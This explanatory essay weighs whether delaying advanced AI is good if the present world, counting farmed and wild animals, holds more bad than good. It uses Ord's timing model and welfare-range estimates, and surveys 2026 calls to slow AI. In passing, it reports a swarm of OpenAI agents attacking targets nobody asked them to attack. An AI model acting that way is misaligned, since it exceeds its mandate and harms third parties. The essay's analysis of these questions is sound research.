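# Is extra time before advanced AI good in expectation if the present world may be bad on balance?

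## What is being asked

Advanced AI means AI able to transform or take over the running of civilisation. A growing number of people want it to arrive later than it otherwise would, and in 2026 the heads of several of the largest AI companies joined them. A delay would add years before the transition, the period in which advanced AI arrives and the future largely takes its shape. Those years would probably look much like the present, so adding them is harmless only if the present world is not bad on balance. That is open to dispute once farmed and wild animals count alongside people. The question is whether extra time before advanced AI is still good in expectation if the world today holds more bad than good.

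The simplest version of the question comes from a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about those dangers, posted an essay there known as "Death with Dignity", which started from the premise that humanity would almost certainly not survive advanced AI. As readers discussed ways to gain time, a commenter called jayterwahl asked whether the average human life is negative as experienced, so that giving the planet three more years would do net harm. Jayterwahl seems not to have had a fixed answer in mind. In a separate note, jayterwahl goes "back and forth" on whether the average human life is negative, and suspects that insects enjoy their lives and are numerous enough to make the planet's total positive.

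### The basic terms

"Good in expectation" refers to expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a good transition to advanced AI is worth 100 units and a failed one 0. If a delay raises the chance of a good transition from 60 to 65 per cent, it raises the expected value from 60 to 65 units. This calculation leaves out the value of whatever happens during the delay.

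The present balance is the good minus the bad in the world in a single year now. Suppose an island has ten people whose years are worth +3 each and forty hens whose years are worth −1 each. The island's balance is −10 if the hens count in full and +30 if they don't count at all. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people trying to do as much good as they can with limited resources), argues that the real world resembles the island with the hens included. It reasons that animals probably dominate the total because there are so many of them, and that their average welfare is probably negative, though both claims are uncertain.

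Adding up welfare to judge whether the world is good on balance requires a neutral point, the level of welfare at which a life is neither better nor worse for the one who lives it than no life. Survey researchers often ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. A life rated 4 is worth having if the neutral point is 2, but worse than no life if it is 5. Moving the neutral point can therefore change a whole population's total welfare from positive to negative, or the reverse, without any change in how anybody feels.

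Pleasures and pains are also hard to put on one scale. In the discussion of *What is a neutral life like*, another post on the forum, one contributor doubts that people's own sense of how intense an experience is can be enough to compare them. Different parts of the brain might produce the feeling and the rating, so two people could feel the same and report different intensities. The contributor suggests using mixed experiences to match pleasures against pains, but concedes that this would have limits.

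Ethical views also differ over whose welfare counts and how. Suppose advanced AI is delayed by ten years. During that time, an old man dies of an illness that the AI would have cured, and a couple have a daughter who would not have existed without the delay. Her life will contain ten units of happiness and four of suffering.

On a person-affecting view, we judge an outcome by how it affects people who exist anyway. The old man's lost years count against the delay, but the girl's existence doesn't count in its favour. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it, whoever exists, so the girl adds six units to weigh against the old man's loss. A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness. If suffering weighs three times as much, the girl's life comes to ten minus twelve, or −2, so her birth counts against the delay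 even though she may well be glad to be alive.

Ordinary reactions to the idea of extinction tend to mix these views. *Would the End of the World really be so Bad?*, an ethics blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, opens with the widespread belief that an end to sentient life would be a catastrophe, very bad for most beings alive at the time and bad in some further way. The harm to those alive at the time is a person-affecting reason. The total view offers one account of the further harm, which is the loss of everyone who would have come later. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* counts animals among those affected and concludes that the extinction of all life would be positive even on person-affecting views. Someone who applies the same kind of view only to people alive now can easily reach the opposite conclusion.

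### Good, improving, or better than the alternative

People arguing about the state of the world tend to conflate three questions: whether the present is good, whether it is getting better, and whether it is better than what advanced AI would bring. Any combination of answers is possible.

If the island's balance goes from −10 this year to −8 next year and −6 the year after, things are improving, but each year still adds more bad than good. Falling child mortality is evidence that things are improving for people. By itself, it does not show whether the world's balance is positive or negative, particularly if the number of animals in poor conditions is also rising.

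Whether the present is good is also a separate question from whether it is better than what comes afterwards. An island at +30 a year has a good present, but waiting may lose a lot of value if advanced AI would raise the figure to +1,000. If advanced AI would bring −1,000, another year at −10 looks better than what would follow. How much value a wait gains or loses depends on whether the later years are lost or only start later, which is left to the calculation.

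This comparison does not arise in the LessWrong comment, because if catastrophe is coming regardless, the only question is whether three more years are worth having. But most people who call for a delay think the transition could go well and want time to make that more likely. On that view, the extra years must be weighed against an earlier start to whatever follows.

### The calls for more time in 2026

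The question has become practical because people who could slow AI down have begun to ask for it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for buying that time.

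In September the chief executive of Anthropic, one of those companies, went further and called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI is playing a growing part in building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. On the day the essay appeared, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

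The appeals have since become more specific. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would include audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that builds AI. He wants Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train successors, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported, and Anthropic has delayed the main training run of a new model by at least six weeks. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a global pact on human control of AI, and that no new laws had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

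People ask for widely differing amounts of time. Amodei rejects a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied for the research group AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

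The difference matters for the value of the added time itself. Six more weeks of the present world add little good or bad compared with ten or twenty more years of it. A six-week delay at one company may also delay advanced AI by much less than six weeks, since its rivals keep working.

These appeals rest on what people could do with the time. Amodei asks of earlier proposals "what would you do with the extra time?", and he answers with alignment work and public deliberation. The statement in *Pacing the Frontier* is only a few sentences long. Its signatories want time to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, and they do not mention whether the added years would be good or bad for anyone living through them. A reader could accept all these reasons whether they think the present world is good, bad or neutral.

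Some of the same people do compare the present with what AI would bring. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. That is a reason to think waiting does harm, whether or not the present world is good on balance. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the happy outcome more than he argues for it. OpenAI, by contrast, says it would rather go without superintelligence than give up human control to get it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This ranks an endless delay above a future in which humans have lost control to advanced AI. Someone who thinks the present is bad could agree with that ranking if they think such a future would be worse.

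### What extra time can change

The most direct effect of a delay is the extra years that people and animals live through. Five years of delay means five more years at close to the present balance of good and bad, or somewhat better or worse if the world is changing. This is the only effect at issue in the LessWrong comment.

Extra time can also change the odds of a good transition, which is the effect the AI companies have in mind. But it could lower those odds. Amodei, for example, worries about authoritarian states. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, one supporter of the proposal says it works only internationally and warns that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

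Background risk is the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If that chance were one in a thousand, a ten-year delay would carry a risk of about one per cent that civilisation never reaches the transition.

Finally, a delay changes who makes the decisions when advanced AI arrives, and what they care about. This matters more if the transition leads to lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions for so long that later generations cannot change them. Altman wrote in a post alongside the OpenAI essay, which NDTV Profit reproduced, that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. It would also have to decide how to treat animals. A society that locked in its values in 2030 might fix the treatment of farmed animals as it then stood. Waiting until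 2040 would allow ten more years of argument, which could lead to better or worse treatment.

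## How to calculate the value of a delay

One can calculate the value of a delay by graphing the world's balance of good and bad over time and comparing areas on the graph. The philosopher Toby Ord developed this method to compare ways people might affect the very long run, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). His discussion of timing is mostly about advancing progress, which means that everything happens somewhat sooner, and a delay is the same change in reverse.

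### Value as the area under a curve

The graph shows years along the bottom and the world's balance in each year up the side. The curve starts at the present balance, v0, and ends at v_end, the yearly value at the end of civilisation's history. The value of the whole future is the total area between the curve and zero from today to the end, with area below zero counted as negative. For example, if the balance stayed at +3 for ten years, those years would be worth 30, the area of a rectangle three units high and ten years wide.

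Ord explains that this calculation requires two assumptions. Good and bad must be at least roughly measurable, or adding them up makes no sense. They must also be assignable to particular times, so that each year has its own value. The total view, which sums everybody's welfare, meets both conditions. A view that judges the future by the average welfare of everyone who will ever live fails the second, because the value of adding one more year depends on how people fare in all the other years.

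Ord also gives later years the same weight as earlier ones. Economists often discount the future, counting a benefit for less the longer people have to wait for it. He rejects this for welfare itself because he thinks people matter equally whenever they live. On this view, a delay is a loss only if it leads to fewer good years or worse ones.

### Inserting the extra years

In Ord's model, a delay of T years moves the entire future curve T years to the right. This leaves a gap between today and the point where the old curve resumes. Ord fills it with a flat line at today's level, v0, which he thinks is the most natural choice. The added years are worth the area under this line, v0 × T.

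What happens at the far end of the graph depends on why civilisation ends. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay by Ord for a research institute, gives the example of a technology that leads to human extinction soon after people discover it. If they discover it five years later, they also die out five years later. This is a moving end. The delayed future contains everything the original one did, plus the added years:

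value of the delayed future = v0 × T + value of the original future

value of the delay = v0 × T

With a fixed end, civilisation stops on a date that the delay leaves unchanged, perhaps because the sun burns out. The curve has moved to the right but the cut-off has stayed where it was, so the last T years of the original future never happen. They would have been worth about v_end × T, which comes off the total:

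value of the delay ≈ (v0 − v_end) × T

This second formula is approximate because the yearly value may change during the final T years. The error is small for short delays. If the yearly value grew by 5 per cent a year until the end, the last ten years would be worth about 7.9 times the final yearly value, whereas the formula gives ten times.

Neither formula depends on the middle of the curve, because a delay shifts the middle in time without changing it. The length of the future doesn't matter either. A civilisation that lasts a million years and one that lasts a billion lose the same amount from a five-year delay if they end at the same level.

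The essay compares advancing progress, when this also brings the end forward, to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song. A delay is like playing the opening track twice. If the listener can stay until the album finishes, all that matters is whether the opening track is good. If the music has to stop at midnight, playing the opening track twice means missing the last song, so the listener has to compare the second play with the song they would miss.

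### Four cases

The table gives the value of a five-year delay in a world that is good and improving, and in one that is bad and getting worse.

| | v0 = +1, v_end = +100 | v0 = −1, v_end = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving end: v0 × 5 | +5 | −5 |
| Fixed end: (v0 − v_end) × 5 | −495 | +10 |

With a moving end, whether a delay is good depends only on whether the present has positive or negative value. Five more years at +1 are a gain and five more at −1 are a loss, however good or bad the final years are. Ord says in passing that bringing everything forward with a moving end makes the future worse unless humanity's present value is negative.

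If the end date is fixed, the value of a delay changes sign in both worlds. In the improving world, five years at +1 replace five years at +100, so the delay does harm. In the worsening world, five years at −1 replace five at −3. The added years are worse than nothing, but they are better than the years they replace, so a delay can do good even though the present is bad.

Whether the present is good or bad can also matter very little. If the present is worth −1 a year and the final yearly value is +100, a delay with a fixed end loses 505 units of value. If the present is worth +1 a year, the delay loses 495, about 2 per cent less.

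Nobody knows which kind of end civilisation faces. Forethought lists asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and the death of the sun as causes of a fixed end. Nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence would cause a moving end, since they depend on how far civilisation has developed. Ord finds both kinds plausible and does not try to say which is more likely.

If f is the chance that the end is fixed, the formulas combine to give a delay an expected value of about (v0 − f × v_end) × T. For the improving world in the table, the delay is worth having only if f is below 1 per cent, because the final years would be far better than the present. For the worsening world, it is worth having if f is above one in three.

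### A future made of stored resources

Ord's curve represents value as a flow, like sunlight, which is lost if nobody collects it when it arrives. Some of the future's value may instead come from a stock, like coal in the ground, which is still there after a five-year delay.

In a note, Ord says that a civilisation might spread out to secure resources, then leave them alone until much later, when it could use the energy more efficiently. He suggests that a tweak to his framework would cover this case, but William MacAskill, a philosopher who commented on the chapter, thinks the change would be considerable. MacAskill's example is a permanent speed-up of all progress that also brings the end of civilisation forward. In Ord's model, civilisation then passes through the same levels in less time, which reduces the total value of a good future. If the future instead consists of using up a fixed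 pot of resources, the speed-up doesn't change the total.

The same reasoning applies to delays, though MacAskill does not extend the example to them. Suppose the resources will yield 10,000 units of value whenever people use them. A five-year delay does not change the 10,000 but adds five years like the present, each worth v0. The total is 10,005 if v0 is +1 and 9,995 if v0 is −1. Again, whether the delay is good depends on the sign of v0, even if civilisation ends on a fixed date, provided there is time to use all the resources first.

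Some of the stock is lost during the wait because the universe is expanding. MacAskill cites Ord's figure that about one five-billionth of the stock goes permanently out of reach each year. If alien civilisations are also spreading and would claim resources first, MacAskill puts the annual loss at about a millionth. At that higher rate, a five-year delay would lose 0.05 units out of 10,000, far less than the 5 units gained or lost in the added years.

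A large enough stock reverses that comparison. At the lower rate, if the stock is worth more than five billion years like the present, each year of waiting loses more value than a present year adds or subtracts. At the higher rate, the threshold is a million years. Ord thinks there is a real possibility that the future is worth more than a billion billion times the next century. If he is right, and waiting loses resources at anything like these rates, whether the present is good or bad on balance makes little difference even in the fixed-stock case.

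### The rest of the world keeps moving

The simple model assumes that a delay pauses everything at once. Forethought describes advancing progress by a year as moving "the entire internal clock of civilisation forward a year", and a delay with a flat line holds that clock still. A pause in AI development would not do this, because babies would still be born, farms would grow or shrink, and medicine and politics would carry on.

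The added years would therefore follow whatever trends are already under way, so the calculation should add up the balance expected in each extra year instead of multiplying today's balance by T. If the earlier island's balance is −10 this year and improves by 2 each year, five more years come to −10 − 8 − 6 − 4 − 2, or −30, compared with −50 if the balance stayed at −10. Eleven more years come to zero, and a longer delay would be a gain. If the balance worsened by 2 each year instead, five years would come to −70. The trend hardly matters for a delay of a few months, but over ten or twenty years it may matter more than the starting balance.

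A delay also changes what comes afterwards, because the transition would begin from a different world. An online reader of Ord's essay supposed that factory farming does more harm than human lives do good and that progress will eventually end it. The reader therefore wanted to get past the present period sooner. Ord replied that this was an unusual argument for progress and might well be correct. The same argument counts against delay, since holding back all progress by five years would mean five more years of factory farms.

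Whether factory farming counts against a pause in AI depends on what would end it. If campaigning and cheaper meat substitutes would be enough, that work could continue during the pause, and factory farming might end no later than it would have otherwise. If the substitutes would need advanced AI to become good enough, the pause would delay the end of factory farming by its full length.

Ord accepts that any real attempt to change the pace of progress would affect some areas more than others. He thinks these uneven effects could matter more in the long run than the change in timing, because they can alter how long civilisation lasts or which values guide it. The slowdown called for in 2026 would be uneven in this way, since it would hold back AI capabilities but not alignment research.

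A delay may also be temporary, if developers lose five years but then work faster until the world is where it would have been anyway. Reversing the signs in Ord's formula for a temporary advancement gives the value of a temporary delay as about (v0 − v_catch) × T, where v_catch is the yearly value when the delayed world catches up. In the improving world from the table, catching up when the balance has reached only +3 would limit the loss to 10 units, compared with 495 if the delay lasted until a fixed end. Once the delayed world has caught up, it no longer matters whether the end is fixed or moving.

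Unlike a pause, a slowdown spreads the extra time over the whole period of development. At four-fifths of the normal speed, twenty years of development take twenty-five, and the five extra years are worth five times the average yearly balance across the period. If everything ran slower for ever and civilisation also ended later, it would spend longer at every level it passed through. The value of the slowdown would then depend on whether the whole future is good or bad on balance, and hardly at all on the present. MacAskill doubts that anyone could change the pace for the rest of history. He expects growth to level off or reach physical limits at some point, in which case a change of speed now only makes that point come sooner or later.

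### Whose balance the curve measures

The examples so far have counted everyone in the world, including animals. But Ord draws his curve for humanity, and he says in the chapter that a lasting improvement in animal welfare would fit the framework only with a change to what the curve represents.

Readers asked Ord online why the curve did not cover all sentient beings. He answered that he definitely wants moral choices to take animals into account, but was unsure whether this approach could do it cleanly. He considered plotting humanity's effect on the welfare of all beings at each moment. He found it surprising that this curve might not stay at zero after human extinction. One reader did not, since humans are not the only beings whose lives have value. Ord explained that he wanted to measure only the value people affect through their choices. Setting the curve to zero once no choices remain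 keeps the analysis simple, and he thinks we should use the simpler version as long as it recommends the same actions.

Mixing the two ways of counting can give the wrong answer about a delay. Suppose an island's people and farmed hens together have a balance of −10 a year, and twenty wild birds at −1 each bring the total to −30. If the people died out, the hens would too, and wild birds would spread over the fields until there were thirty-five, for a balance of −35 a year. The sea will cover the island on a fixed date, whatever anyone does.

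If the people have five more years there, with a moving end, those years have a total balance of −30 × 5, or −150. They replace five years in which the birds would have had the island to themselves, worth −175, so the delay is worth +25. Although the island's balance is bad, an extra year with people is better than the year without them that it replaces. Someone who stops counting when the people die out will leave out the replaced years and value the delay at −150.

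The formula v0 × T gives the years after civilisation ends a value of zero. That is right if whatever ends civilisation also kills the animals, or if v0 is the difference that people make, which on this island is +5 a year. If v0 is the world's total balance and animals outlive civilisation, the calculation has to subtract the yearly value of the world that remains. Otherwise, two people who agree on every fact about the island could disagree about whether the present has positive or negative value, because one uses −30 for v0 and the other uses +5.

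The problem is smaller with a fixed end, because the animals then have the same number of years to themselves with or without the delay. Measuring from a different baseline shifts v0 and v_end by the same amount, as long as the baseline stays constant, so the gap between them doesn't change.

AI makes it even harder to say where the curve stops. MacAskill points out that "humanity" might or might not include aligned AI systems, uploaded human minds, or misaligned AI whose actions are good or bad in themselves. He says a misaligned system that promotes suffering is much worse than one that promotes something valueless. A curve that drops to zero when humans lose control gives both outcomes the same value.

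It is safer to extend the curve of the world's value over time for as long as anything good or bad is happening, whoever is in charge. Suppose the world is worth −10 units a year now, and AI will take it over and make it worth −1,000 a year until some fixed date. Delaying the takeover by five years replaces five years at −1,000 with five at −10, a gain of 4,950 units. If the world would be worth +1,000 a year under the AI, the same delay would lose 5,050 units.

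### The full expression

So far the delay has only moved the future in time. Adding its effects on the odds of a good transition and on background risk gives the following expression, which is this reference's own synthesis and does not appear in Ord or MacAskill:

**value of a delay ≈ value of the added years**
**− value of the final years lost**
**+ change in the odds of a good transition × what is at stake**
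**− background risk during the delay × expected value of the future**

The years added by a delay of T years are worth v0 × T if the yearly balance stays at v0, or the sum of the yearly balances if the world is changing. If civilisation ends at a fixed date, the delay also removes final years worth about v_end × T. If the end moves later with the delay, this loss is zero when nothing follows civilisation. Otherwise, the delay replaces years of whatever would have come next. If the future depends on a fixed stock of resources, the loss is the share that becomes unreachable during the delay.

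The stakes are the value of the future after a good transition minus its value after a bad one. If a bad transition leaves a world with so much suffering that its value is negative, the stakes are larger than the value of the good future alone.

The last line is background risk. Ord notes that advancing progress might avoid the risk that the skipped years would have carried, in which case a delay would add risk. This applies to dangers present every year, such as accidental nuclear war, but not to dangers that come from taking a particular step, such as inventing a new weapon, because taking the step later doesn't in itself make it more dangerous. If the expected value of the future is negative, this line changes sign, and the added risk of losing that future counts in favour of delay.

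The lines for odds and background risk grow with the length of the future, but the loss of a few final years does not. In Ord's example of a civilisation that would last a million years, moving everything by one year matters about as much as changing the chance of survival by one in a million.

This example applies the expression to invented numbers. Suppose a good transition leads to a hundred years at +10, worth 1,000 units, and a bad one leaves nothing. The chance of a good transition is 60 per cent, so the future has an expected value of 600. A five-year delay would raise that chance to 65 per cent. Background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and the present balance is −1.

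The added years subtract 5 units, and the better odds add 5 per cent of 1,000, or 50. Background risk over five years is about 0.5 per cent, which subtracts 3 from the expected 600. With a moving end, the delay loses no final years and is worth +42. With a fixed end, it also loses five years at +10 each in the 60 per cent of cases where the transition would have gone well. That subtracts another 30 and leaves +12. The exact figure is closer to +9, because better odds also make it more likely that the lost years would have been good.

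With these numbers, if the end moves, the delay does harm only if the present is worse than about −9 a year. If the end is fixed, the threshold is about −3 a year.

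## Whether the present world contains more good than bad

The thresholds in the worked example are useful only if we have some idea of the actual balance of good and bad in the present world. If we count only people, the balance is probably positive. Counting farmed animals as well may make it negative, and including wild animals makes both its sign and its size very uncertain.

### People

When surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best life they could have, the world average is between 5 and 6. Whether that makes the average life good depends on the neutral point, the score at which a life is neither good nor bad.

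In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill looks at small surveys that asked people directly where the neutral point lies. Respondents tended to put it at about 2 or lower. If the average life is at 5.5 and the neutral point is at 2, the average person is 44 per cent of the way from neutral to the best possible life. That falls to 10 per cent if the neutral point is at 5, and if it is at 6, the average life is worse than no life.

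People may not answer the question about the neutral point as researchers intend. Someone might call a life rated 1 worth living because they would be horrified if a friend in that position died, or because the friend has children to look after. Neither reason shows that the life is good for the friend.

Another approach is to ask people whether they would live their lives again, with every event the same and no memory of the first time. This lets them weigh the good and bad parts for themselves. But people may say no because they want a different life, or yes for the sake of their children, who would not otherwise exist.

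Researchers can also contact people at random moments and ask how they feel, or whether they would skip what they are doing if they could. This method comes closest to answering jayterwahl's question about life as experienced, because it does not depend on memory. But it can miss other things people care about. A father up at night with a sick baby might want to skip the experience, but would still want to have been there for the child.

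All these methods leave out people who cannot answer, such as babies and people with advanced dementia, and they rarely reach people in prison camps. These gaps could matter a lot, because one very bad life can outweigh several good ones. If nine people are at +3 and one is at −30, the total is −3 even though nine in ten have good lives.

MacAskill concludes that most people alive today, but not all, have lives worth living. That seems the best reading of the evidence, though it assumes that the neutral point is low and that the worst lives are not bad enough to outweigh the rest.

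The trend in welfare is less clear than rising incomes and falling child mortality suggest. Researchers have long argued over the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average reported happiness has hardly risen over decades of economic growth. If average welfare has stayed the same and is positive, total welfare has still more than doubled since 1961, because the population has grown from three billion to eight billion.

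### Adding farmed animals

To compare people with farmed animals, researchers multiply three numbers for each species:

**total welfare = number alive × welfare range × average position in the range**

An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states it can be in, with the human range set at 1. Its position within that range runs from −1 (the worst state possible for its species) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (the best).

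A rough 2023 estimate applied this formula to people and the most common farmed animals for every year from 1961 to 2021. It put the average person at +0.6 by 2021. It gave chickens a welfare range of 0.332 and an average position of −0.5, and there were slightly more than four chickens per person. Four chickens total 4 × 0.332 × −0.5 = −0.66, which slightly outweighs one person's +0.6.

This result could easily go the other way. If the chicken's welfare range is below 0.30, the person outweighs the four chickens. The total is also positive under another estimate, in which farms hold 24 billion chickens at any one time, or about three per person. Three chickens come to −0.50, leaving a total of +0.10.

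Fish and shrimp then determine whether the total is positive or negative. The table uses the lower chicken count, an estimate of 230 billion farmed shrimp, and a round figure of ten farmed fish per person. The welfare ranges and positions come from the 2023 estimate.

| | Number per person | Welfare range | Position | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.60 |
| Chickens | 3 | 0.332 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
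| Shrimp | 29 | 0.031 | −0.4 | −0.36 |
| Fish | 10 | 0.056 | −0.44 | −0.25 |
| Pigs | 0.13 | 0.515 | −0.4 | −0.03 |
| Cattle | 0.19 | 0.332 | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| **Total** | | | | **about −0.5** |

On these figures, the combined balance is negative by nearly as much as the human balance is positive. Halving all the animals' welfare ranges would bring the total to just above zero. Moving the human neutral point would also change the total a lot. A person only 10 per cent of the way from neutral to the best life contributes +0.1, which is too little to offset the −0.17 from a single chicken.

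The 2023 estimate also shows how the balance may have changed. In 1961, there were at most 1.3 farmed chickens per person. The estimate put their contribution at about −0.22 and the average person's at +0.4. The total stayed positive and fairly steady for about twenty years, then turned negative and fell faster and faster, mainly because the numbers of chickens, fish and shrimp grew quickly.

The estimate held each animal species' average welfare constant, which probably understates the decline because many more animals now live in crowded industrial farms. It also assumed that human welfare rose from +0.4 to +0.6, which the Easterlin paradox gives reason to doubt. Keeping humans at +0.4 would make the present total even lower.

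### How far to trust the welfare ranges

The figures for chickens, pigs, fish and shrimp come from Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, based on a research project that ran from 2021 to 2022. Because nobody can directly measure how intensely a chicken feels pain, the researchers chose about a hundred traits that might be linked to the intensity of feelings, such as how flexibly an animal learns, and searched the literature for evidence of each trait in 11 farmed species. They combined the results using several models, then adjusted for the chance that each species is sentient, meaning able to feel anything at all.

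A welfare range of about a third means that a chicken's best and worst feelings are about a third as intense as a person's at any given moment. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, because a comparison of whole lives would also have to account for people living much longer. The yearly balance doesn't need that adjustment, because it counts the animals alive at any one time.

The uncertainty is very large. Rethink Priorities' estimate for chickens runs from 0.002 at the 5th percentile to 0.869 at the 95th, so three chickens at −0.5 could contribute from −0.003 to −1.3. Critics of the 2023 estimate said this uncertainty should have been its main finding, since global welfare could just as well be positive and rising. Some called the inputs made up. The author agreed that the intervals would be wide and had used single figures to keep the calculation simple.

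Those single figures are medians, but an expected value requires the mean, which can be much higher. For shrimp, the median is 0.031 and the 95th percentile is 1.149. The top 5 per cent of the estimates therefore add at least 0.057 to the mean, and the rest of the upper half adds at least 0.014. With a mean of at least 0.07, 29 shrimp per person contribute −0.8 or worse, which outweighs the person's contribution even without counting the chickens. But this conclusion depends on the most extreme estimates, which there is little reason to trust.

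The ranges also rest on the assumption that a species can feel pleasure as intensely as pain. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a chicken whose welfare can go from −9 to +1. Its range is 10, the same as that of a chicken whose welfare can go from −5 to +5. But halfway to the worst state is −4.5 for the first chicken and −2.5 for the second, so one animal can be suffering almost twice as much as another with the same range and relative position.

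In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) objects to the model that contributes most to the results. That model gives a species a higher welfare range the more traits it has. An animal may score low just because few people have studied it. The model also records a trait as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos could both count as social though their social lives differ hugely. And it isn't clear that the traits make feelings more intense. Anxiety, for example, might crowd out other emotions without raising the peak intensity of feeling.

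Bob Fischer, who led the project, accepted these limitations in a reply to Brobin. He called the models "toy models" and said he had never taken the precise figures very seriously. Some corrections would raise the ranges and others would lower them. He still thinks it makes sense to start from small differences between species and ask for evidence before assuming larger ones, at least if welfare consists only of how experiences feel. On that approach, a lack of evidence keeps the animal figures fairly high. Someone who starts by believing that human feelings are far more intense would likewise have little evidence to change their mind.

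One critic suspects that people rarely study the moral weight of animals in depth unless they already care unusually strongly about animals, and that other researchers would have reached lower figures. Global welfare would have been roughly flat if the animal weights in the 2023 estimate had been three times lower, and would have risen if they had been ten times lower.

The project's defenders replied that people who care little about animals are biased too, and that most of them have never examined their assumptions. Fischer had written a book criticising arguments for veganism. One of the heads of Rethink Priorities valued a year of human life at about 300 chicken years before reading the research, and at about three afterwards. Ordinary opinion is also less hostile to the high figures than the critic expected. In a survey of Belgian adults, most said that a bird's welfare range was equal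 to a human's. This evidence weakens the suspicion that the researchers found what they already believed, though it doesn't show that the figures are right.

### Newer estimates and neuron counts

The project's results also appeared in a book, *Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer, 2024), with similar welfare ranges. A reader who replied to Brobin found that raising an animal's neuron count, as a fraction of a human's, to the power of 0.188 reproduces the book's ranges fairly well.

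A chicken has about 200 million neurons and a person more than 80 billion, a ratio of about one to 400. Raising this ratio to the power of 0.188 gives the chicken a welfare range of 0.32. An exponent of 0.5, which means taking the square root, gives 0.05. An exponent of 1, which makes the welfare range directly proportional to the number of neurons, gives 0.0025.

*Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* (2025) uses this method to compare people with farmed animals and several groups of wild animals. People outweigh the farmed animals if the exponent is at least 0.61, which would give a chicken a welfare range of about 0.026. That figure is well within the span of Rethink Priorities' estimates for chickens, though far below the median.

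In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill weighted people and farmed animals in proportion to their neuron counts (an exponent of 1) as a rough guide. He found that people collectively outweigh all farmed animals by thirty to one. The combined balance would then be negative only if the suffering of chickens and fish were at least forty times as intense as average human happiness.

But neuron counts may be a poor guide to feeling. Brobin points out that many neurons may be for tasks like arithmetic, and that neurons differ in size, firing rate and number of connections. If most of the extra neurons in a human brain have nothing to do with pleasure or pain, an exponent of 1 is far too high.

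The balance for people and farmed animals therefore depends mainly on how quickly the capacity for feeling falls as brains get smaller. The middle estimates of the most thorough project point to a negative balance, but a modest change to them makes it positive.

### Whether wild animals have good lives

Lives below the neutral point may be especially common in species whose young mostly die soon after birth, according to *Core Concepts* (2023), an introduction by the research group Wild Animal Initiative. Atlantic cod are an extreme case, since only about one hatchling in a million reaches adulthood.

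In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature because most animals have far more offspring than can survive, so the typical animal dies painfully soon after birth. He supported this argument with a mathematical model of evolution, and many later writers cited his result.

In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff and Ng (2019) corrected an error in the model and found that either suffering or enjoyment could be greater. In the model, animals enjoy reproducing successfully and suffer when they fail, and a larger gap between the two feelings motivates them more strongly. But producing feelings uses resources, and each animal has a limited supply.

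Let n be the number of animals that fail for each one that succeeds. Let C_E be the resources spent on enjoyment after a success, and C_S those spent on suffering after a failure. The average budget per animal, M, is then:

M = (C_E + n × C_S) ÷ (n + 1)

The paper's worked version assumes that spending C on a feeling produces an intensity of ln(αC + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm and α measures how much feeling the resources produce. Each additional unit of spending therefore adds less feeling than the one before. Natural selection divides the budget to make the enjoyment of a success plus the suffering of a failure as large as possible. The solution is:

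average suffering − average enjoyment = ln[((αM + 1)(n + 1) ÷ 2)ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ nⁿ] ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose two animals fail for each one that succeeds. If αM is 1, the successful animal gets 1.10 units of enjoyment and the two failures together get 0.81 units of suffering, so enjoyment exceeds suffering. If αM is 2, the totals are 1.50 units of enjoyment and 1.62 of suffering, so suffering is greater. In this model, species with more intense feelings (a higher αM) are therefore more likely to suffer on balance.

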